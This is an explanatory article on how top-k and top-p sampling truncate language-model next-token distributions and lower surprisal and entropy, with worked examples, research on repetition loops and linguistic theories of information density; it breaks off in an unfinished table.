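# Why top-k and top-p sampling make language-model text predictable, and the information-content argument against them

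## How does a language model choose its next word, and what do top-k and top-p remove?

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of writing continues. It produces only probabilities, so a separate procedure has to use them to choose the words. Top-k and top-p sampling are two such procedures. At each step, they discard the less likely candidates and draw at random from the rest. Both date from the late 2010s and became standard settings in the software that runs language models.

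The information-content argument against top-k and top-p starts from information theory, which defines a less probable event as carrying more information. Both methods discard the least probable words, and so the most informative ones. Critics hold that this makes the text blander and more repetitive than what people write. Defenders answer that text drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities soon drifts into nonsense.

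### From scores to probabilities

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce, has something like ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Aboulalaâ, in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), lays out how the probabilities arise. The network compresses the text so far into a single list of numbers, typically some thousands long, and every token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's score, or logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the softmax function then converts the whole set into probabilities:

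P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is always about 2.72 times as probable. Because an exponential is never zero, softmax gives every token some probability, including tokens that would make the sentence gibberish. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution, and its tail consists of the many tokens that each have a very small probability.

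Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into the" and the model's vocabulary has only six tokens: *glass* with probability 0.5, *bowl* with 0.2, *cup* and *jug* with 0.1 each, and *saucer* and *sink* with 0.05 each. The numbers are invented, and a real distribution covers tens of thousands of tokens, but six are enough to show what top-k and top-p do.

Aboulalaâ warns against describing a language model as predicting "the next best word". Its output is the entire distribution, and picking one token from it is a separate decision, which falls to a decoding rule. The software appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes a fresh distribution for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the rule picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product with one factor per token, where the bar means "given":

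P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each choice changes all later distributions. If the rule picks *sink*, words about sour milk become more probable in the next sentence, whereas picking *glass* makes words about drinking more probable.

### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

The surprisal of a token, also called its information content, is the negative logarithm of its probability:

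s(v) = −log₂ P(v)

With a base-2 logarithm, surprisal is measured in bits, and halving a token's probability adds one bit. In the milk example, *glass* has a surprisal of 1 bit, *bowl* 2.32, *cup* and *jug* 3.32 each, and *saucer* and *sink* 4.32 each. A token with probability 1 would have a surprisal of zero, because a reader already certain of it learns nothing from seeing it.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution, with each token weighted by its probability:

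H = Σ P(v) × s(v)

*Glass* contributes 0.5 bits to the entropy, *bowl* 0.46, *cup* and *jug* together 0.66, and *saucer* and *sink* together 0.43, for a total of 2.06 bits. The two least likely tokens hold a tenth of the probability but supply about a fifth of the entropy, so a rule that removes them removes a larger fraction of the entropy than of the probability.

Perplexity expresses average surprisal as a number of equally likely options. It is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, here 2 to the power 2.06, or about 4.2. The choice after "She poured the milk into the" is therefore about as uncertain as a pick among four equally likely tokens, even though six are possible. A finished text also has a perplexity, calculated from the average surprisal of the tokens that occur in it, and a lower value means more predictable text. If three tokens in a row had probabilities of 0.5, 0.1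 and 0.05, their average surprisal would be 2.88 bits and the perplexity of the passage about 7.4.

### Taking the likeliest text

Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, takes the most probable token at every step. After "She poured the milk into the", it always writes *glass*. For some prompts this is clearly right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is", where "Paris" has a probability of 0.92.

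Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it can miss a more likely sequence. Suppose *glass* has probability 0.5 and *bowl* has 0.2. The most likely token after *glass* has probability 0.3, and the most likely token after *bowl* has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks *glass* and produces a two-token continuation with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. It misses the continuation that starts with *bowl*, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

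Beam search partly fixes this. It tracks several partial texts at once, extends each by one token, scores every extension by the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and keeps the best few. The number it keeps is the beam width. With a width of two, it would keep both *glass* and *bowl* and end with the better pair. Each token's log probability is negative, so extending a text lowers its score. To offset this, *The Hitchhiker's Guide* divides the sum by the text's length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1.0. Beam search can still miss the most probable text, because it may drop the beginning of that text early on.

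Whether the most probable text is desirable depends on the task. According to *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, beam search does well where the length of the output is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation, and less well for dialogue and stories. A source sentence determines nearly everything about its translation, while a story's premise determines very little of the story. For *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) collected about 300,000 stories from a Reddit forum where users post premises for others to write up. The average premise has 28 words and the average story about 735, and a great many different stories would have fitted the same premise equally well. Researchers call tasks with this much freedom open-ended generation.

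Maximising probability produces poor text in open-ended generation. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large model the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 soon got stuck repeating the name of Mexico's national university. At widths of 64 and above, the highest-probability continuation it found was to stop immediately. Part of the cause is that each time a phrase repeats, the model assigns a higher probability to its repeating again, a feedback loop the team also measured.

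### Drawing at random

The model can instead draw the token at random. Aboulalaâ pictures a dart landing at random on a line of length 1, which is divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. In the milk example, *glass* covers 0 to 0.5, *bowl* covers 0.5 to 0.7, and *cup* covers 0.7 to 0.8, so a dart that lands at 0.74 selects *cup*. Over many throws, *glass* is selected about half the time and *sink* about one time in twenty.

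Pure sampling draws each token from the model's full, unaltered distribution. It is the only method that produces texts with exactly the frequencies that the model's probabilities imply. But it can pick a token from the tail at any step, and a long text takes many steps. Fan and colleagues point out that a single bad draw can harm the rest of the text, because a very unlikely word creates a context that never occurred in training, and everything after it has to build on that context. On the unicorn prompt, pure sampling from GPT-2 Large gave text that had almost nothing to do with the opening.

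Temperature is a milder way to restrict sampling. It divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, *glass* rises from 0.5 to 0.79 and *sink* falls from 0.05 to 0.008. At T = 2, the distribution is flatter, with *glass* at 0.32 and *sink* at 0.10. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Lowering T makes unlikely tokens rarer, but at any T above zero they all keep a nonzero probability.

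### Top-k and top-p

Truncation does close it. A truncation rule picks a set of permitted tokens, the truncation set, and gives every other token a probability of exactly zero. The permitted tokens' probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the rule divides each of them by their total, the retained mass. Hewitt, in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, writes all such rules in one form, where A is the truncation set and m the retained mass:

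P′(v) = P(v) / m if v is in A, and P′(v) = 0 otherwise

Truncation rules differ only in how they choose A.

Top-k sampling puts the k most probable tokens in A, whatever their probabilities. Fan and colleagues used it with k = 10 to generate stories. Their model had a vocabulary of about 105,000 words, so top-k kept only about one word in ten thousand at each step. They found it much more effective than beam search, which produced short, generic sentences, and they chose it over pure sampling to exclude very unlikely words.

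With k = 3 in the milk example, top-k keeps *glass*, *bowl* and one of *cup* and *jug*, which are tied. Implementations break such ties by the tokens' order in the vocabulary (*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, 2026), so suppose *cup* comes first. The three remaining probabilities sum to 0.8, and dividing by that sum gives 0.625 for *glass*, 0.25 for *bowl* and 0.125 for *cup*. *Jug* can no longer be chosen, although the model gave it the same probability as *cup*.

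Top-p sampling fixes the retained mass instead of the number of tokens. Holtzman and colleagues, who proposed it under the name nucleus sampling, define A as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p:

Σ P(v) ≥ p, summing over the tokens v in A

For top-p, the software sorts the tokens from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches p. With p = 0.9, the running total in the milk example goes 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, so the software keeps four tokens. It then divides their probabilities by 0.9 so that they sum to 1, which raises *glass* from 0.5 to 0.556.

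| Token | Pure sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.5 | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.556 |
| bowl | 0.2 | 0.127 | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| cup | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| jug | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.111 |
| saucer | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| sink | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |

Truncation doesn't change the relative probabilities of the tokens it keeps, so *glass* is 2.5 times as likely as *bowl* before and after the cut. Temperature changes these ratios but removes no tokens. At T = 0.5, *glass* becomes 6.25 times as likely as *bowl*.

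Users often combine temperature with top-k or top-p, and with top-p the order matters. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones in either order. But as *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out, temperature does change the probabilities that top-p adds up. In the milk example, applying a temperature of 0.5 first raises the combined probability of *glass* and *bowl* to 0.92, so top-p at 0.9 keeps only those two tokens. Applying top-p first keeps four tokens, and temperature then changes their probabilities. By default llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, truncates before applying temperature, while the widely used transformers library applies temperature first, so the same settings can permit different words.

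Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p to avoid both the loops that come from maximising probability and the incoherence that comes from pure sampling. Top-k had the same purpose. Holtzman's team agreed that it produced much better text than beam search or pure sampling, but objected to its fixed k.

### Flat and peaked distributions

Hundreds of words could plausibly follow "The story begins with". In an idealised case, 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.01, so the entropy is 6.64 bits and the perplexity is exactly 100. Top-k with k = 10 keeps ten of these tokens, chosen only by their order in the vocabulary, and removes the other ninety, which the model rated just as likely. Rescaling then multiplies the probability of each remaining token by ten.

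Now suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92 and spreads the remaining 0.08 evenly over 80 wrong answers, at 0.001 each. The entropy is only 0.91 bits. Here k = 10 is too large, because it keeps nine wrong answers alongside "Paris", and the rescaling makes each slightly more likely than before.

No other value of k works for both cases. Raising it to 50 keeps half of the flat distribution but also keeps 49 wrong capitals, and about one draw in twenty would name one of them. Lowering it to 1 ensures that the model names the right capital, but it also makes every story opening greedy, with the model always choosing the most likely token. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps ninety tokens in the flat case and only "Paris" in the peaked one.

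According to Holtzman and colleagues, the nucleus, the set of tokens top-p keeps, usually contains between one and a thousand tokens. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles and recorded what each rule would have kept at every position. Top-k kept 92 per cent of the probability on average with k = 50, and 82 per cent with k = 10. Top-p at 0.9 also kept 92 per cent, with an average of 86 tokens, and at p = 0.95 the average rose to 211 tokens. The probability kept is higher than p because the last token admitted usually carries the total past the threshold. Although k = 50 and p = 0.9 keep the same share of probability on average, they can remove quite different amounts at a given position, and top-p keeps the fewest tokens where the model's prediction is sharpest.

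Hewitt objects that top-p removes good words when the distribution is peaked. When a document opens with "My name", a GPT-2 model gives "is" a probability of more than 95 per cent, so top-p at 0.95 removes "was", the possessive "'s" and a comma, all of which are good English. After an opening "Donald", GPT-2 Large under the same setting permits only "Trump". A token just outside the threshold can have a probability of nearly 0.05. In a vocabulary of 50,000, that is nearly 2,500 times what it would have if all tokens were equally likely, so it is hard to dismiss as noise from the tail. Hewitt accepts that removing so much can be useful when the prompt is a question with one right answer. In prose, though, top-p avoids top-k's problem of removing too many tokens from flat distributions but removes too many from peaked ones, which newer rules with a minimum probability try to prevent.

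### Who sets the rule

People who run an open model on their own machine can choose k, p and the temperature freely, but customers of the large commercial services increasingly cannot. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if they set temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, fixes top-p at 0.95 for Kimi K2.6, so top-p sampling is applied to every answer that model gives on its platform.

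## Why does cutting off unlikely words lower the information in a text?

Top-k and top-p sampling remove the least probable tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Each removed token is no more probable than any kept token, so its surprisal is at least as high. Truncation therefore lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution whenever it removes anything, for any model and any preceding text.

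### The fall at a single step

Call the average surprisal of the kept tokens S and that of the cut tokens C. Each average weights a token by its share of its own group's probability. The kept tokens hold a share m of the total, the retained mass, so the full entropy H is a mix of the two averages:

H = m × S + (1 − m) × C

In the milk example with k = 3, the kept tokens (*glass*, *bowl* and *cup*) have an average surprisal of 1.62 bits, and the cut ones (*jug*, *saucer* and *sink*) average 3.82. Weighting these averages by each group's total probability gives the entropy of the full distribution, 0.8 × 1.62 + 0.2 × 3.82 = 2.06 bits. No cut token has a lower surprisal than any kept one, so the cut average C is at least as large as the kept average S. The entropy H is a weighted average of the two, so the kept tokens carry at most H bits on average.

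Rescaling then takes off some more. Dividing every kept probability by m makes each token more probable by the same factor, which changes each surprisal by log₂ m, a negative number because m is below 1. With m = 0.8 the change is −0.32 bits, and the surprisal of *glass* drops from 1 bit to 0.68. The entropy of the truncated distribution is therefore

H′ = S + log₂ m

For k = 3, this gives 1.62 − 0.32 = 1.30 bits. For p = 0.9, S is 1.81 and log₂ m is −0.15, so it gives 1.66 bits. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely tokens, falls from about 4.2 to 2.5 under top-k and 3.2 under top-p.

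S is the surprisal of the chosen tokens under the unaltered model, which researchers usually use to calculate the perplexity of generated text. H′ measures how open the choice actually was. The gap between them matters most for flat distributions, as a comparison of two examples from the previous section illustrates: the story opening, with its 100 equally likely tokens, and the question about the capital of France.

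| Case and rule | Retained mass m | Full entropy H | Kept tokens' surprisal S | New entropy H′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, k = 3 | 0.8 | 2.06 | 1.62 | 1.30 |
| Milk, p = 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.06 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Story opening, k = 10 | 0.1 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 3.32 |
| Story opening, p = 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 6.49 |
| Capital, k = 10 | 0.929 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Capital, p = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0 |

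Top-k halves the entropy of the story opening without changing S, because all 100 tokens were originally equally surprising. Scoring the resulting stories with the unaltered model would therefore not reveal that 90 of the 100 openings had become impossible.

Surprisal measures only how improbable a word is, so the derivation treats an unlikely word that is apt the same as one that is false. In the capital question, top-p removes all 0.91 bits of entropy, which came entirely from the chance of naming the wrong city.

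The drop in entropy also depends on removing the least likely tokens. Banning *glass*, the most likely token, and keeping the other five would raise the entropy of the milk example from 2.06 bits to 2.12.

### Over a whole text

The result so far holds for one step in a given context. The entropy of a whole text is the sum of the entropies at every step, each averaged over the contexts that the decoding rule produces. Truncation changes those contexts, so lowering the entropy in each context doesn't guarantee lower entropy for the whole text.

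Suppose a model gives token A probability 0.9 and token B probability 0.1. After A, 1,000 tokens are equally likely, and after B, only one is possible. Under pure sampling, the two-token continuation has an entropy of 9.44 bits. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes B at the first step and 100 of the 1,000 tokens at the second. The entropy still rises to 9.81 bits, because every continuation now includes a choice among the remaining 900 tokens.

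This case is contrived, and measurements on actual model output show the opposite. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large and scored them with the same model. Pure sampling gave a perplexity of 22.7, top-p at 0.95 gave 13.1, and top-k with k = 40 gave 6.9. These equal 4.5, 3.7 and 2.8 bits per token. Removing unlikely tokens at each step directly accounts for only part of the drop. Holtzman's team attributed the high perplexity of pure sampling partly to a problem Fan and colleagues had pointed out, that unlikely tokens spoil the context for later ones. Truncation avoids most of those contexts, so later tokens are more predictable too.

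### The repetition loop

Context matters most when a text starts to repeat itself. Holtzman's team found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, whatever their length and whether they came from human writing or from random sampling.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect more closely in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of randomly chosen words, repeated each sentence 100 times, and recorded the probability that a 750-million-parameter model gave to each token. One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of tokens. The average probability rose with each further repetition until it levelled off. It rose faster and higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. People rarely write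 the same full sentence twice in a row, and such repeats made up only 0.02 per cent of the Wikipedia text.

Greedy decoding loops the most because it writes highly probable sentences, which reinforce themselves most strongly. Top-k and top-p sampling loop less, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is because sampled sentences start out less probable and a random draw can interrupt the copying. Both advantages shrink as k or p gets smaller, and at very low settings sampling becomes as repetitive as greedy decoding.

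Truncation can keep a model repeating itself. Suppose a model has begun to repeat a ten-token sentence and gives each token that would continue the copy a probability of 0.9. Under pure sampling, the chance of completing one more copy is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, so the loop will probably end within a sentence or two. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only the token that continues the copy at each step, so the chance of another copy is 1 and the loop cannot end unless the model's probabilities change.

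*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* proves that, for any p above 0.5, top-p leaves the loop's token as the only candidate exactly when the model gives that token a probability of at least p. The position is then locked. Pure sampling never locks a position, since every token keeps some probability. Top-k alone doesn't either when k is 2 or more, because it leaves at least one other candidate. But llama.cpp applies top-k before top-p by default, and the rescaling raises the loop token's share, so top-p can lock at a lower original probability. A low temperature has a similar effect in software that applies it before top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, top-p at 0.9 locks any position where the loop token's original probability is 0.823 or more.

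To measure how often this happens, the study gave eleven instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, text that repeated the same sentence or snippet up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of the repeated sentences and snippets stayed locked through the last ten repetitions, depending on the model, while none locked under pure sampling. Half of the ordinary sentences had reached the threshold at every position after 5 to 71 repetitions.

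Common repetition penalties don't necessarily let a text escape a loop. They subtract from the logits of tokens that have already appeared, and if the amount is capped, they only raise the probability at which the loop locks, meaning that sampling excludes every other token. With a cap of 2, top-p at 0.9 locks once the loop token's probability before the penalty reaches 0.985, and a well-established loop often exceeds that. In the same tests, a penalty that grew with every earlier occurrence in the whole text left no unit locked at the end.

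These experiments start with a loop already under way, so they measure how hard it is to leave a loop, not how often one starts. Truncation mattered less when the models wrote freely. In 360 attempts at structured output such as lists, tables and data files, Qwen3-4B looped until it hit the length limit 59 times with its developers' recommended settings, which include top-k and top-p. Without truncation, at the same temperature of 0.6, it did so 53 times. The same change reduced Llama-3.1-8B's count from 54 to 40. Pure sampling at a temperature of 1 reduced the counts to 24 for Qwen and 0 for Llama. Low temperature therefore accounted for more of these endless loops than truncation did. At low temperature, removing truncation leaves only a tiny chance of escaping a loop, which rarely helps within a limit of 3,000 tokens. None of Qwen's attempts at ordinary prose looped under the default settings,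 and only 7 per cent of Llama's did.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a formula for how temperature affects a model's chance of escaping a loop. At low temperatures, the chance of escaping during one cycle approaches e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the smallest logit gap along the cycle between the loop's token and its closest competitor. With a gap of 5, the chance is about 1 in 150 at T = 1 and about 1 in 1,300 at T = 0.7. Experiments on small models fit this formula, and larger models in the same family fell into loops with wider gaps, which are harder to escape.

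### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, have made loops a practical problem again. For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues built 700 problems that tend to trigger loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and puzzles with many interlocking conditions. When a loop began, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell abruptly towards zero. They trace this to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Attention concentrates on the very start of the text and on the most recent tokens, so once the recent tokens are all repeats, nearly everything that shapes the prediction favours another repeat.

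Looser sampling reduced looping, though unevenly. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model looped on 92 per cent of the problems at a temperature of 0.1 with k = 5, on 62 per cent at 0.6 with k = 15, and on 19 per cent at 1.0 with k = 30. Phi-4-reasoning's rate fell from 53 to 41 per cent, then rose to 48. Temperature and k changed together, and top-p was on throughout, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of truncation. Among the 2025 commercial models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5 per cent of the problems with reasoning mode on.

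Sampling settings don't create the tendency to loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through simple networks of points. When one training example in a thousand contained a loop, the model's probability of repeating a loop rose towards 1 as the loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly flat. The team suggests that large models may learn the same tendency from some heavily repeated passages in ordinary training text.

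They also found that larger models loop less at low temperature. A 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, one trained on a stronger model's output, looped in 76 per cent of its greedy answers to competition mathematics problems, compared with 37 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model in the same series. This is compatible with the deeper loops of larger models in the previous study, because a better model may make fewer of the mistakes that start a loop and still be less likely to leave one.

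Loops that arise naturally are also likely to reach the top-p threshold early, because their repeated tokens have high probabilities from the start. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had a language model continue them greedily. The model fell into repetition in 82 per cent of cases, and the repeated tokens already had high probabilities in the first cycle. When the researchers induced the same repetitions by placing two copies in the prompt, the probabilities started much lower and then climbed.

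### Words that come in pieces

Truncation ranks tokens, which aren't always whole words. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, gives each common word its own token and builds many rarer words from shared pieces. A shared piece has the combined probability of all the words it could begin, so it can enter the truncation set even if none of those words would have done so alone.

Suppose a model is completing "Her reply was" and considers only five words. In one version, each word is a single token. In the other, *unfair*, *unkind* and *unclear* all start with the token *un*, which therefore has a probability of 0.54. Pure sampling gives the same result in both versions, but top-k with k = 2 does not:

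| Word | Model's probability | k = 2, one token per word | k = 2, shared *un* |
|---|---|---|---|
| blunt | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| terse | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0 |
| unfair | 0.20 | 0 | 0.36 |
| unkind | 0.18 | 0 | 0.33 |
| unclear | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

If each word is a single token, top-k with k = 2 keeps the two most likely words, *blunt* and *terse*, and excludes every word that begins with *un*. If those words instead share the token *un*, top-k keeps *un* and *blunt* at the first step, then *fair* and *kind* after *un*. This excludes *terse*, although it is more likely than any word beginning with *un*. Top-p with p = 0.5 keeps only *un* at the first step, because its probability alone meets the threshold, so it excludes *blunt*, the most likely word.

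The entropy lost also depends on the splitting. The full choice among the five words has 2.31 bits of entropy. Top-k leaves 1.00 bit in one version and 1.58 bits in the other, though the model assigns the words the same probabilities in both.

So truncation can favour words that share a beginning with other words over less expected words that have their own token, and some people suspect that this contributes to the stock vocabulary of chatbots. The example shows the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size in a large model, where k is more often 50 than 2. Several things also limit the effect.

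The bias applies only to words that the tokeniser splits. If *under* has its own token, the model learns during training to put the word's probability on that token, and *un* gains nothing from it. Any token that many continuations share benefits, whatever its length. The whole word *in* does, for example, because it can begin "in fact", "in time" and "in the end". When a word is split into several pieces, every piece has to survive the cutoff, which is how *unclear* dropped out.

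Tokenisation also shifts the probabilities in the opposite direction, before any truncation. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates that, in models with 850 million parameters, a word would be about 2.7 times less probable if its token were missing from the vocabulary and the model had to spell it in pieces. A word with its own token therefore has an advantage, which may outweigh what it loses when a shared piece ranks above it.

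## Why would human writers avoid the most predictable words?

Removing unlikely tokens lowers the surprisal of a model's text. Critics count this as a loss because they think people write differently. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The more probable a token is in its context, the less information it carries.
2. People write to tell readers something new.
3. Human writing therefore keeps returning to less probable tokens.
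4. So a decoding rule that favours probable tokens produces text that is unlike human writing and tells its readers less.

The link between probability and information is undisputed because it is Claude Shannon's definition from the 1940s. Measurements also support the claim that human writers avoid the most predictable words. Holtzman and colleagues found that human-written web text had a perplexity of 12.4 under GPT-2 Large, or 3.6 bits per token, while greedy decoding from the same model produced text with a perplexity of 1.5, or 0.6 bits per token. Human text seldom stayed highly probable for several tokens in a row. It is less clear why people write this way, and whether the reason counts against top-k and top-p as well as greedy decoding.

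### Not stating the obvious

Holtzman's team conjectured that the gap is an intrinsic property of human language, citing the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) treated conversation as a cooperative effort and listed maxims that people expect one another to follow. Two of them concern quantity and call for giving as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compares this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

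Holtzman's team took this to show that people avoid stating the obvious, and so would avoid text in which every word is as predictable as possible. The team added that training larger models in the usual way, to predict one token at a time, was unlikely to solve the problem.

Grice only partly supports this. One of his two maxims on quantity warns against saying too much, although he had doubts about it, since extra information may merely waste time. He also told speakers to be brief and orderly and to avoid obscurity, and this advice usually favours the expected word. He admitted that he wrote the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information efficiently, when they also talk to influence what others do.

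People's reluctance to state the obvious can't explain why they avoid a language model's most probable words, because the model's probabilities already reflect that reluctance. Rohde, Futrell and Lucas (2021), in *What's new?*, imagine a speaker who looks into a room and reports that it is full of people, of zombies or of air. The room is almost certainly full of air, but hardly anyone would say so. A language model is trained on what people write, so after "The room is full of" it should give *air* a low probability, and therefore a high surprisal. A writer who avoids the obvious remark is then choosing a more probable token.

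Rohde and colleagues offer a better explanation of how informing someone can lead to improbable words. Even if a speaker is likely to report something unusual, there are so many unusual things to report that each has a tiny probability. Suppose *people* has a probability of 0.2 after "The room is full of" and 800 other words have 0.001 each. Four writers in five would use a word with a one-in-a-thousand probability, without any of them trying to be surprising. Top-k with k = 50 would exclude 751 of those 800 words, while top-p at 0.9 would exclude 100.

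Speakers also tend to mention what is unusual. In studies, people are more likely to mention a banana's colour if it is pink than if it is yellow, and a stabber's weapon if it is an icepick than if it is a knife. Whether readers share this preference depends on the setting. In decades of experiments, people have processed plausible sentences more easily than implausible ones. But Rohde and colleagues found that people read about odd events, such as chopping carrots with a shovel, faster than typical ones, such as chopping them with a knife, when the setting led them to expect news. These settings included text messages and stories about unusual characters, and the difference appeared mainly at the end of the sentence.

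### Spreading information evenly

A theory from linguistics predicts instead that speakers aim for a steady flow of information. In *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction*, Levy and Jaeger proposed that speakers avoid both peaks and troughs in surprisal, a principle they call uniform information density. They give two reasons. A steady rate close to the most a listener can take in conveys a message quickly without too many errors. It also saves effort if difficulty rises faster than surprisal does. For example, if a word's difficulty were the square of its surprisal, two 2-bit words would have a total difficulty of 8, while a 4-bit word and a 0-bit word would have a total difficulty of 16.

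They tested the idea on the word *that*, which English speakers can include or leave out in questions like "How big is the family that you cook for?" Without *that*, the word *you* both signals a new clause and supplies part of its content. Suppose the chance of such a clause after *family* is 1 in 8, and the chance that it starts with *you* is 1 in 4. Then *you* carries 3 + 2 = 5 bits. If the speaker includes *that*, it carries the 3 bits for the new clause, and *you* carries only 2.

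Levy and Jaeger collected 3,452 clauses in which *that* is optional from recorded American conversations. Speakers left out *that* more often when the next word would have been easy to predict without it. The predictability of the clause still helped explain their choices after the researchers accounted for speech rate, clause length and other known influences.

Jaeger (2010), in *Redundancy and reduction*, extended the test to sentences such as "My boss confirmed that we were absolutely crazy", where *that* is optional. A new clause is less expected after *confirmed* than after *thinks*, so speakers should include *that* more often after *confirmed*. Across the corpus, the amount of information carried by the start of the clause was an important predictor of their choice. Jaeger's more exact version of the hypothesis is that, where grammar offers several ways to express a message, speakers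 prefer the one that spreads its information most evenly, though not every word has to carry the same amount.

Uniform information density counts against greedy decoding, which produces long stretches of near-zero surprisal. But it also gives people a reason to avoid very improbable words. The speakers in these studies added a predictable word because the next one would otherwise have carried too much information. A sampling rule that excludes the words with the highest surprisal has a similar effect.

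The even spread of information is also only a tendency. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) finds that surprisal generally jumps at the start of a new sentence in Bengali, German and English. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) describes uniformity in whole texts as a pull towards an average rate, and suggests that many of the remaining ups and downs reflect the structure of phrases and of the text.

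Some of this unevenness may be useful. *Expect the Unexpected?* (Lin and Zeldes, 2026) studied 70,000 mentions of people, places and things in 16 kinds of English text. The study placed either a central or a minor subject of a document in front of each of its sentences, such as "Discrimination:" or "Psychologists:" for a text about discrimination. Sentences were about a third of a standard deviation less surprising than average after the most central subjects, and close to average after minor ones. So one well-chosen word can make much of the rest of a text more predictable. Top-k and top-p don't account for this benefit because they filter each token only by its own probability.

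Lin and Zeldes also report that central subjects are themselves more surprising than minor ones, but this evidence is weak. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it reversed in a regression that accounted for the length, position and structure of each mention.

### What to say and how to say it

The argument treats a writer's choice of message and choice of wording as one decision. Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) separated the two in *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*. They took 309 sentences from recorded conversations, cut each one off after its main verb, and had GPT-4o write other endings. Some endings paraphrased what the speaker had said, and others could say anything that fitted the context. They then measured the surprisal of every ending with a small GPT-2 model.

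Among endings with the same message, the speaker's own was the least surprising 53.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.5 per cent expected by chance. Among endings that could say anything, it was the least surprising only 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent by chance. Evenness predicted the speaker's choice less well. Among the paraphrases, the speaker's ending was the most even 34.1 per cent of the time when measured from one word to the next, and 24.1 per cent when measured over the whole sentence.

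So once these speakers had decided what to say, they tended to say it in the most predictable way. This counts against the argument if the argument is about wording, but not if the improbable words are mostly those that determine the message, such as a name or an unexpected fact. Cutting an odd synonym then matters little to the reader, while cutting the unexpected fact changes what the text says.

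The figure of 53.4 per cent may be too high. A model that has to write ten or more paraphrases of one remark soon runs out of natural ones, which makes the speaker's wording look more probable by comparison. The study also covers only one point in each sentence of casual speech, whereas writers have time to revise.

### A hundred coin flips

Human text can be less probable than the most probable text even if writers aren't trying to inform anyone. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. But anyone would expect about 60 heads and be astonished to see 100.

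| Result of 100 flips | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of getting any of them | Bits per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
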